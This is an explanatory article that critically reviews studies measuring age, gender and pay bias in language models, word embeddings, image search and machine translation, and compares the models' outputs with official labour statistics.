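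(0.3² × 10²) / (0.3² × 10² + 1 − 0.3²) = 9 / 9.91 = 0.91

This simplified example treats the coordinates as independent and ignores differences in length between embeddings, but it shows how two lines can rank words almost identically for a reason unrelated to women's ages. One such reason might be the number of words in a job title, since "chairman of the board" and "director of research" are phrases, while "secretary" and "intern" are single words.

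The result held when the researchers changed the sentences for the gender line, lengthened the word lists for the age line and controlled for how common each word is and how many meanings it has. They found the same pattern in eight other models, including GPT-4 and older embeddings such as Word2Vec and GloVe. The older embeddings work differently from GPT-2, giving each word one fixed list of numbers, so GPT-2's peculiarities can't be the whole explanation. Positions on the two lines also predicted official figures on age and gender, although a statistically significant relation can still be weak.

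Measuring the angle between the lines would test the geometry directly, as would placing words unrelated to people, such as "table" and "river", on both lines. If the positions of those words were also strongly correlated, much of the 0.87 would come from the method. The main article reports neither check. The link between women and youth is probably real, given how often it recurs, but 0.87 is a poor measure of its strength.

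### The résumé experiment

The test of ChatGPT is easier to interpret, because its results are ages in years. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. They generated 20 résumés for every combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total. For each résumé, they asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience.

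ChatGPT made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger on average than those with male names. Those with female names had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. When the researchers let ChatGPT choose the applicant's gender, the men were 1.3 years older than the women, so the age gap doesn't depend on the 32 names. With no name or gender in the prompt, the average age was between those for men and women.

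The occupations are an unusual mix that includes harpist, astronaut, logician, fashion model, cardiologist and even "art student", but no drivers, cleaners, cashiers or carpenters. The researchers took the list from an earlier experiment on science, technology and the arts, so the result may not hold for most American jobs.

ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants scored higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score, and men gained more from age than women. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored above men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* first reports that ChatGPT ranked women as less qualified, and mentions only near the end that young men did worse than young women.

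The differences in score were small. Each year of age added about 0.04 points after the researchers controlled for the job and the name, so the 1.6-year age gap between women and men would change the score by less than a tenth of a point. Over 30 years, the extra benefit that men got from age was about 1.2 points. That could still matter to an employer who interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants, because the fitted scores were all between about 94 and 98.

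Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that ChatGPT gave older men the highest ratings even when their résumés came from the same initial information as the women's. These ratings can't show whether ChatGPT rewards age itself, because that information was little more than a job and a name, and ChatGPT wrote the rest, giving different people different careers. An older applicant usually has more experience, which an employer might reasonably score higher. Changing only the birth date or the name on a finished résumé would separate the effect of age or gender from that of experience.

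### Are women really as old as men in the same job?

Researchers need to know the actual ages of working women and men before they can call the age gap a distortion. Guilbeault and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence.

There was no clear difference between the ages of women and men in the American workforce as a whole from 2009 onwards. Across occupations, the share of women in a job was almost unrelated to its median age. The correlation was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, and was not significant in any year from 2011 to 2023. This correlation can fairly be compared with the one in the embeddings, since both are calculated across jobs, either as words or as official categories. If text reflected the workforce, job words associated with women would not be linked to younger ages than those associated with men. The match is imperfect, however, because only 867 of the 3,495 words correspond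 to official occupations. "Intern" and "novice", which strongly suggest a person's age, have no official category.

Neither result shows whether women and men in the same job are the same age, which is what the résumé test needs. An invented example with two jobs of 100 people each shows why:

| Job | Women | Men | Median age of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 87, all aged 42 | 13, all aged 47 | 42 |
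| Engineer | 17, all aged 37 | 83, all aged 42 | 42 |

Women are five years younger than men in both jobs. But the two jobs have the same median age despite very different shares of women, and across both jobs combined, the median woman and the median man are both 42. A model that made every woman five years younger than her male colleagues would be right, but it would look wrong when compared with the workforce totals or the correlation across jobs.

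The third piece of evidence does give separate ages for women and men. The researchers say that official figures by age, sex and detailed occupation are unavailable, so they used median ages for five broad groups (management, sales, services, production and transport, and natural resources and construction). The published tables are no more detailed than this, but researchers could calculate finer figures from the survey's individual records. Women had a higher median age than men in sales, services and production in every year from 2019 to 2023, while Google Images showed men as older.

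This supports the claim that the pictures exaggerate men's ages, but the researchers made the comparison with images, not résumés. The comparison is also least informative about the jobs in the résumé test. Most of those, from cardiologist to schoolteacher, belong to the management group, which also covers professional work. The article reports that the images exaggerated the age gap in that group, but not that women were older. Some professions do have a real age gap. In law, for example, younger workers are mostly women and the oldest are mostly men. An average gap of 1.6 years might therefore be close to the truth for doctors, professors and chief executives, though it might not be for nurses and fashion models.

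Published reactions have not emphasized this point. Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) collected comments from three outside experts. One praised the comparison with official data as rigorous, but noted that it covers only the United States and that nobody knows how the bias gets into the models. Another, Marian Blanco Ruiz, said the research tools are themselves biased and suggested adding qualitative work. In Science News, computer scientist Danaé Metaxa called the findings "notable and harmful". Metaxa did not work on the study but co-wrote the earlier audit that its names and prompts came from.

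### Jobs for each generation

Another way to test for age bias is to give a model the person's age and see which job it chooses. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models for 200-word descriptions of people from five generations. Half the prompts stated the generation, and the other half instead gave a first name that was popular only in that generation. Each model wrote 50 descriptions per generation for each kind of prompt.

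All four models gave Baby Boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, the job of teacher more often than any other. When the prompt stated the generation, the share who were teachers was 90% for GPT-4o mini, 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for Llama 3.1 70B and 26% for Command R+. With names alone, the shares were between 30% and 70%. No single occupation employs close to a quarter of older Americans.

The table shows GPT-4o mini's most common job for each generation.

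| Generation | Born | Prompt states the generation | Prompt gives only a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | Teacher (90%) | Teacher (44%) |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | Marketing manager (38%) | Graphic designer (50%) |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | Digital marketing specialist (72%) | Graphic designer (58%) |
| Generation Z | 1997–2012 | Social media manager (58%) | Graphic designer (62%) |
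| Generation Alpha | 2013–2023 | Student (38%) | Graphic designer (50%) |

In the bottom row, most of GPT-4o mini's descriptions gave members of Generation Alpha an adult's job, even when the prompt named the generation. This is clearly a mistake even without statistics, because the oldest members were about 11 when the models came out. The wording of the prompts may partly explain it, since they asked for an occupation and, in the researchers' example, referred to a "man".

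With 50 descriptions per group, a share of 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gap between 44% and 90% is much larger than that, so naming the generation produced a much stronger stereotype than hinting at it.

Wang, Brignac and colleagues did not compare the jobs with official data, because they considered real distributions of occupations hard to obtain. A rough comparison is possible for the American workforce, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of workers in each age band for each occupation, though the bands don't line up exactly with generations and leave out retired people. The median age of each occupation would be less useful, because it doesn't show which jobs are typical for a 65-year-old.

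### Newer models and older applicants

The *Nature* study's résumé results come from a 2024 model, and tests published in 2026 have produced conflicting results. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from 2025 or later, each as a base model and after post-training. Most of the 76 occupations in their test require a bachelor's degree. The model read a job advertisement and two applicants' profiles, then chose one applicant to interview. The researchers signalled age through the year of graduation, which made the same applicant appear to be either 22–35 or 45–58.

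In all ten post-trained models, looking older lowered an applicant's chance of an interview, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training increased this penalty in eight of the models, and the average increase across all ten was 3.6 points. IBM's Granite 4 had no age bias before post-training and a 10-point penalty afterwards. In OLMo 3, the change came from instruction tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to pick well-matched applicants.

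Bone and colleagues also counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected. Among post-trained models, this group included 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. If an employer switched to a different model, these applicants would usually still be rejected.

The two tests treat experience differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the higher scores that GPT-4o mini gave older people. GPT-4o mini wrote longer careers for the older applicants. Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation year, so the older applicant listed no more experience than the younger one. A model could reward experience and still penalise age. The models and tasks also differed, and no study has run both tests on the same model.

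The results by gender may also have changed since 2024. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 13 models judged résumés from women and men. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest-generation model tested, significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Ten of the others favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear preference. The study didn't measure age, so it doesn't show whether older men still do best, but it makes that risky to assume.

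Models' stated views on older workers differ from their hiring choices. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models to rate their agreement with statements about hiring. All ten firmly rejected the claim that favoured younger workers, but most agreed only weakly with the claim that favoured older workers. Overall, nine leaned slightly towards older workers. A model could easily reject age discrimination in principle and still pick the younger of two applicants. *BiasLab* cites the *Nature* findings and recommends repeating its test separately for women and men, which would show whether the preference for older workers extends to older women.

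In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 22 everyday topics, including employment, career growth and online banking. A third of the prompts asked for a story about "a person" without giving an age. The main characters in those stories were typically young adults and rarely middle-aged or older. By comparison, half of American workers are over 42, though the workforce is only a rough reference because many of the topics have nothing to do with work. When the prompt asked for an older adult, the stories often centred on loss, routine and help from younger people.

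Links between age and particular jobs seem to vary more between models. *StereoTales* (2026) looked for recurring associations in stories from 23 models. Ten linked students with social services, but only two linked retired people with agriculture. The second link has some basis in fact, since American farmers are much older than most workers.

### Why median age is seldom the yardstick

None of these 2026 tests compares the ages of the workers a model describes with the median age in their occupation. Even large audits that use official figures tend to leave age out. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, compared the gender and race of 1.5 million fictional workers with the makeup of the actual workforce.

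The main obstacle is that texts seldom state a character's age. English prose reveals gender through "he" and "she", but it has no such marker for age. Sojib and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each story and estimate the main character's age where the text didn't give it, using clues such as career stage, family and retirement. These estimates can introduce the stereotypes under study. If the model labels anyone starting a career as 22, a story about a 45-year-old who changes careers counts as a story about a young person.

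Researchers can avoid guessing ages by asking the model for them, as Guilbeault and colleagues did with the date of birth, but the request may change what the model writes. If a model generates birth dates as though it were still 2023, everyone will be three years too old when their ages are calculated for 2026. This wouldn't affect the age difference between women and men, but it would distort a comparison with the official median age.

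An occupation's median age gives little information about individual workers. If a model made every nurse 42, it would match the official median almost perfectly while leaving out every nurse in her twenties or sixties. The median also combines men and women, so it can't show whether a model's female nurses are too young. Stewart and Mihalcea could still use median age to look for patterns in translation errors because they only needed to know which occupations have older workers than others.

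The share of workers above or below a certain age is often more practical than the median age. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* gives an age ratio as well as a gender ratio for each of its job words, using the Bureau's 2023 figures. Where a word such as "cleaner" covers several official categories, the researchers took a weighted average, which works for shares but not for medians. Age shares also suit the many tests that use age groups, such as Bone and colleagues', whose applicants were either under 36 or at least 45.

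## What the tests have found about earnings, and about the three figures together

Official earnings figures are useful for checking whether a model's pay estimates for each job are roughly right, but they are a poor guide to whether it should offer women and men different pay. The official pay gap partly reflects differences in hours and experience, while most tests describe two applicants who are identical apart from their gender. A model that offered the woman less by exactly the official percentage would match the statistics but still discriminate against her.

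### Salary offers beside census earnings

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, had GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 70B act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary. They picked 320 first names from American voter and mortgage records, 40 for each combination of gender and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The 28 jobs ranged from surgeon and accountant to yoga teacher and rapper.

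In one version of the test, the prompt contained little more than the job and the name. In the other, it included one of 20 real biographies for that job, with the original names and gendered pronouns removed. Each biography appeared with all 320 names, so only the names could cause a difference in average pay between groups.

Without biographies, GPT-3.5 offered women and men significantly different salaries in four jobs, and women got more in three of them. Llama 3's offers differed significantly in 12 jobs, and women got less in 11. Adding biographies made the test 20 times larger and therefore better at detecting small gaps. With them, women got lower offers in nearly every job with a significant gap. The gaps averaged 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and 1.17% for Llama 3.

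Some groups of women fared worse. For surgeon jobs, Llama 3 offered White men an average of $404,350 and Hispanic women about $20,000 (4.9%) less. But both models offered Black men more than White men in 16 of the 28 jobs. In the same study, both models preferred women when they had to choose whom to hire, so a model can prefer to hire women and still offer them less.

The researchers then compared median offers with median earnings from the American Community Survey for 18 of the jobs. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on the model and the version of the test. The table shows some of the offers, using the averages for White men's names with biographies.

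| Occupation | Official median, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | $343,990 | $366,656 | $404,350 |
| Dentist | $186,740 | $127,866 | $136,500 |
| Lawyer | $153,540 | $131,434 | $158,606 |
| Professor | $81,492 | $116,128 | $130,250 |
| Registered nurse | $78,932 | $87,438 | $97,438 |
| Secondary school teacher | $63,636 | $63,266 | $70,269 |
| Personal trainer | $40,982 | $59,278 | $65,612 |

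GPT-3.5's offer was almost exactly right for teachers, but 32% too low for dentists and 45% too high for personal trainers. The correlation is high despite these errors, partly because surgeons and physicians earn much more than people in the other jobs. For GPT-3.5's offers to White men, the correlation is 0.96 across all 18 jobs and 0.88 without those two. Some of the mismatch may not be the model's mistake, because an offer to a new employee differs from what the median worker earns.

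### Which pay gap should a model show?

Nghiem and colleagues also compared the models' pay gaps with the official ones. In the 16 jobs with figures for both sexes, women's and men's median earnings differed by 13% on average, and women earned more in only three (dietitian, interior designer and paralegal). The models' average gaps were between 0.14% and 1.01%, so their average error against the official gaps was 12 to 13 percentage points. A model that offered everyone the same salary would also have an error of 13 points, so this measure counts equal offers as a large error.

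Their comparison by race and gender sets official median earnings for people in all sorts of jobs against the models' offers for the same 28 jobs. In the official figures, Asian men earned $83,743 and Hispanic women $40,664, a difference equal to 63% of White men's earnings, while the models' offers to the eight groups differed by no more than 5%. Much of the official difference comes from the groups holding different jobs, which the test rules out by design.

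*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) has the same problem. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked three separate questions: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The largest gap in any industry was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. The overall gap was under 3 cents.

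The researchers note that this gap is smaller than the one in the United States, where women working full-time earn 84 cents for each dollar men earn. But the 84-cent figure covers women and men with different jobs and experience, while the models judged identical résumés. Testing whether the models are fairer than employers would require comparing them with employers who judged identical résumés too. The models are also old, since the study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis.

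Official pay gaps are a more suitable reference when a model is asked to describe the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues asked four models for profiles of American workers, each with a gender and a salary. All four ranked occupations by pay moderately well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80, but greatly overestimated the salaries of chief executives and others in prestigious jobs. The typical gap between men and women in the same job was $7,592 in the official figures, $750 in Gemini 2.5's profiles and $0 in those of the other three models.

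Those profiles are wrong for a survey simulation or a study of household budgets, because they describe a country without a pay gap within occupations. The same equality would be desirable in a tool that recommends salaries. The evidence for it is limited, however, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics published earnings for both sexes in only 25 of the 41 occupations, and a model's pay could be compared only in jobs for which it had produced both women and men. That left between 11 and 24 occupations per model.

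### Salary advice from newer models

A chatbot's advice on what salary to request in a negotiation can be checked against official earnings only if the prompt gives a place and a year. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), researchers asked models for an opening figure for junior and senior "specialists" in five fields, and specified Denver and 2024. They avoided the San Francisco Bay Area, which an earlier study had used, because its technology salaries are unusually high. The answers would still be hard to match to a median, because no official category corresponds to "specialist".

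The largest recent test found wider gaps than the salary-offer studies. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 queries about job negotiations. In 6,000 of these queries, the user was a 35- or 45-year-old marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant who stated their gender. The models gave men salary targets that were on average $2,408 higher than those for women with the same qualifications.

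The other 80,000 queries went in equal numbers to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and signaled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models advised men to ask for more. The difference averaged $5,820 but ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Claude accounts for about two thirds of that average, and the difference for the other three models averaged roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the difference than on its average size.

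The models also ranked 25 other terms of employment that a candidate might negotiate. The odds that a model ranked remote work or parental leave higher for women than for men were more than 2 to 1, while stock options and relocation assistance ranked higher for men. These differences matched 500 Americans' ratings of whether each term suits a breadwinner or a caregiver. The correlation between the breadwinner–caregiver rating and the extra priority for men was −0.71.

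Born and colleagues did not compare the salary targets with official earnings. That comparison isn't needed to measure the gap between identical candidates, but it would help to estimate how much the advice could cost women. If the men's target is already well above what employers pay, a woman who asks for less may lose little. If both targets are below the going rate, the lower one could cost her money every year, since later raises are usually a percentage of current salary. The study also doesn't show how people respond to the advice.

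Other tests from 2026 found that most models now slightly favour women's résumés. The older salary studies show that the two findings are compatible, because picking a candidate and naming a salary are different tasks.

### Which jobs the models recommend women for

A model can also lower women's pay by steering them towards worse-paid jobs. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job site and had six open models choose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to interview. They matched each advertisement to a detailed occupation in the American classification by comparing embeddings.

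The share of advertisements for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%. When the researchers swapped the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt, Ministral went from 1.4% to 99.9%, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. The table also gives the average of the two orders, which cancels out much of this effect.

| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, order reversed | Average of both | Pay of women's jobs relative to men's, at an equal split |
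|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% | −48% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% | +16% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% | −9% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% | −57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% | −9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% | −13% |

Only three of the six models favoured men in the original order, and only two do on average, although the paper's abstract reports that most models tend to favour men.

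For the last column, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also ranked the advertisements by each model's probabilities for "Mr." and "Ms.", then adjusted the cut-off until the woman won half of them. They report the pay differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. In five models, the jobs that went to women advertised lower pay than the jobs that went to men. Ministral's figure is the least reliable because its answers depended so strongly on the order.

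The pay gap arises mainly because the models sort women and men into different occupations. Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Its small pay gap disappeared once the researchers compared jobs of the same type in the same occupation and state. Across the broad occupational groups, how often it chose women correlated at 0.84 with how often employers explicitly asked for them, although only 2% of advertisements stated a preference for either sex.

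This study groups jobs by official categories but takes its pay figures from the job advertisements, only 36% of which gave a salary. The site lists mostly service jobs that pay more than typical Indian work. The results therefore show whether models would direct women to worse-paid vacancies on this site, but not whether the models' choices match the Indian labour market.

### Earnings and apparent age

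One study, Guilbeault and colleagues' *Nature* article on online images, links earnings to both gender and age. It found that men were more likely to look older than women in Google's pictures of an occupation if the occupation was well paid. The correlation was 0.11, so earnings account for only about 1% of the variation in the age gap between pictures of men and women. The article's summary describes the age gap as "starkest" for occupations with higher status and earnings, which might suggest a much stronger relation.

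The test also counts the same occupations several times. Its 4,444 observations are combinations of an occupation and a year from 2015 to 2022, but the pictures are the same for every year and an occupation's relative pay changes slowly. Each occupation can appear at most eight times, so there are at least 556 occupations. With 556 independent observations, a correlation of 0.11 has a test statistic of about 2.6, compared with 7.4 for all 4,444, which is still above the usual threshold of about 2.

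A second result also loses statistical significance under the same check. Guilbeault and colleagues report that men look older in pictures of occupations where men out-earn women by more, with a correlation of 0.04 and a test statistic of 3.05. If each occupation were counted once, the statistic would fall below 1.4, even with all 867 occupations in the study included. The pay gap probably varies more from year to year than earnings do, so the repeated rows may add a little information, but not eight times as much.

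### Translation mistakes and all three figures

Repetition matters even more in Stewart and Mihalcea's study of translation, which is unusual in using earnings, female share and median age together. They combined 50 occupation words, each in male and female form, with five sentence patterns such as "X kissed Y" and six words for a partner, including "fiancé" and "wife". This gave up to 3,000 sentences in each of French, Italian and Spanish, half of them about same-gender couples. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft translation services then translated the sentences into English. A translation counted as correct if its pronoun matched the worker's gender, as in "her wife" for a female lawyer.

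Amazon's service did best, but it was right about only 51% of same-gender couples, compared with 100% of other couples. Across the services, accuracy on same-gender sentences ranged from 15% for "judge" to 66% for "athlete".

Stewart and Mihalcea then used a logistic regression to predict whether each same-gender sentence was translated correctly. Their coefficients imply that Amazon's service has a 79% chance of correctly translating a French sentence about a woman and her fiancée in an average occupation. The table shows how that chance changes when one official figure is a standard deviation higher and the other two stay the same. The standard deviations are calculated from the 29 words in their appendix that have all three figures.

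| Official figure | One standard deviation | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Chance of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median earnings | about $31,000 | −0.19 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Female share | about 28 points | −0.31 | 0.73 | 73% |
| Median age | about 5 years | −0.12 | 0.88 | 77% |

The word for the partner matters far more than any of these. Replacing "fiancée" with "wife" lowers the chance from 79% to 16%, probably because "his wife" is such a common phrase in English.

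Stewart and Mihalcea thought the services might treat couples more fairly when the occupation was well paid, had many women or had young workers. The results for earnings and female share were the opposite. As they expected, accuracy was lower for occupations with older workers. They suggest that the services may have learned more conservative norms for well-paid jobs, such as dentist, and for jobs with older workers, such as farmer. The regression can't test this. Counting how often each occupation word appears near "his wife" or "her husband" in English text would give more direct evidence of the cause.

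The stereotype explanation for the female share covers only half of the sentences. If a service associates secretaries with women, it should be more likely to wrongly turn a male secretary's husband into "her husband". But the same association should help it with a female secretary's wife, because "her wife" is correct. The regression has a single coefficient for both kinds of couple, so it may average two opposite effects. Estimating the effect separately for male and female workers would show whether the explanation holds.

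### How much evidence 11,070 sentences contain

The regression treats 11,070 sentences as separate pieces of evidence. This is reasonable for comparing Amazon with Google, since both translated every sentence, but it is a serious problem for the three official figures, which are the same in every sentence about a given word. For example, all 270 same-gender sentences about a judge have the same earnings, female share and age. The sentences seem to come from 41 words, so the regression has at most 41 different values of each figure.

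Suppose translation services do badly on "judge" for a reason unrelated to pay, such as a quirk in the training text. That quirk will produce many wrong translations, and the regression will treat each as separate evidence that high earnings lower accuracy. Generating another thousand sentences about judges would make the result look more certain without making it more reliable.

Researchers can allow for this by grouping the errors by occupation word, as Gadhia and colleagues did with their stories. The coefficients stay the same but the margins of error grow by a factor of roughly

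√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of sentences per word, here 270, and *ρ* is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from differences between words. Even a small *ρ* makes a large difference. The table shows what would happen to the test statistics, which need to be beyond about 2 in either direction to be significant. The first column translates *ρ* into how much accuracy would typically differ between words for unexplained reasons, if average accuracy is about 40%.

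| Unexplained difference between words | *ρ* | Earnings | Female share | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as the published regression assumes | 0 | −7.0 | −11.5 | −3.9 |
| About 7 points | 0.02 | −2.8 | −4.6 | −1.6 |
| About 11 points | 0.05 | −1.8 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| About 15 points | 0.10 | −1.3 | −2.2 | −0.7 |

Differences of this size are plausible. The gap between 15% for "judge" and 66% for "athlete" is far larger than chance would produce with 270 sentences per word, and the three official figures are unlikely to explain all of it. The link with female share would probably remain, the link with earnings might not, and the link with age probably would not. Even grouped standard errors tend to be slightly too small with only 41 words. Stewart and Mihalcea published their data and code, so anyone could replace this rough calculation with an exact one.

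### Overlap, missing words and a few extreme jobs

When predictors are correlated, their effects are hard to separate in a regression. If all the well-paid jobs in the list also had older workers, for example, a regression couldn't show whether pay or age was behind the errors. The correlations are modest across the 29 words with all three figures: 0.07 between earnings and female share, 0.26 between female share and age, and 0.31 between earnings and age. Correlations of this size widen the margins of error by less than 10%, which is small compared with the effect of repeated sentences.

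A few extreme jobs are a bigger concern. Dentists, lawyers, pharmacists and judges account for about two thirds of the variation in earnings among those 29 words, so the earnings result depends heavily on how the services handle those four words. Farmers and judges, whose median ages are 56.0 and 53.1, account for 30% of the variation in age. "Judge" is in both groups and has the lowest accuracy of any word. Rerunning the regression without it would be a simple check on both results.

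Missing data removed some of the most informative words. The appendix has no row for "athlete", the word with the highest accuracy, or for "doctor", "surgeon", "dancer", "senator", "student", "consultant" and "entrepreneur". Athletes tend to be young, so including them might have strengthened the link with age. The 12 words with only some of the figures seem to have stayed in the regression, but it is unclear how the software handled the gaps. Filling in a missing median age with the average would have changed the age estimate little, but filling in zero would have made teachers and engineers by far the youngest workers in the data.

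### American figures for French, Italian and Spanish

Stewart and Mihalcea assume only that the order of occupations by earnings is similar across countries, but their regression uses standardised dollar amounts. An American dentist, at $152,233, counts as about three standard deviations above the average occupation. If dentists in Italy or Spain earn more than most people but by a smaller margin, the regression gives them too much influence. Using each occupation's rank instead of its dollar figure would match the assumption.

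Random mismatches between countries usually weaken a link, so using American figures is more likely to have hidden a link than to have created one. American figures may also suit this test better than they appear to, because the mistake occurs when the service writes "his" or "her" in English, and what it learned about who has a wife probably came partly from English text.

Newer translation studies use local figures, though they test how services translate a worker's gender, not how they treat couples. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) matches German job words to groups in the German labour office's statistics. Local figures like these can introduce their own matching errors. The groups are broad, so engineers and machinists share one. "Umzugshelfer", someone who helps people move house, is in the woodworking group with carpenters.

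*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, which compared translations from Basque with Basque labour statistics, also tested translation into Basque. Translations from Spanish scored slightly better when the people in the sentence were men, but the difference was rarely significant, and translations from English showed no consistent pattern. Gender bias in translation can therefore depend on the direction as well as the system.

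### What has changed since 2023

Stewart and Mihalcea presented their results in August 2024, but they tested the 2023 versions of translation services. Providers update these services often, and many people now translate with chatbots instead, so the 51% accuracy may not describe any system in use today. No later study seems to have repeated the test on same-gender couples, though this would be easy because the sentences are public.

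Researchers could also study all three figures together without generating any new text, because Van der Linden and colleagues' full set of 1.5 million profiles is public and gives each worker's age, gender and salary. The ages could be checked against the median age that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for each of the 41 occupations.
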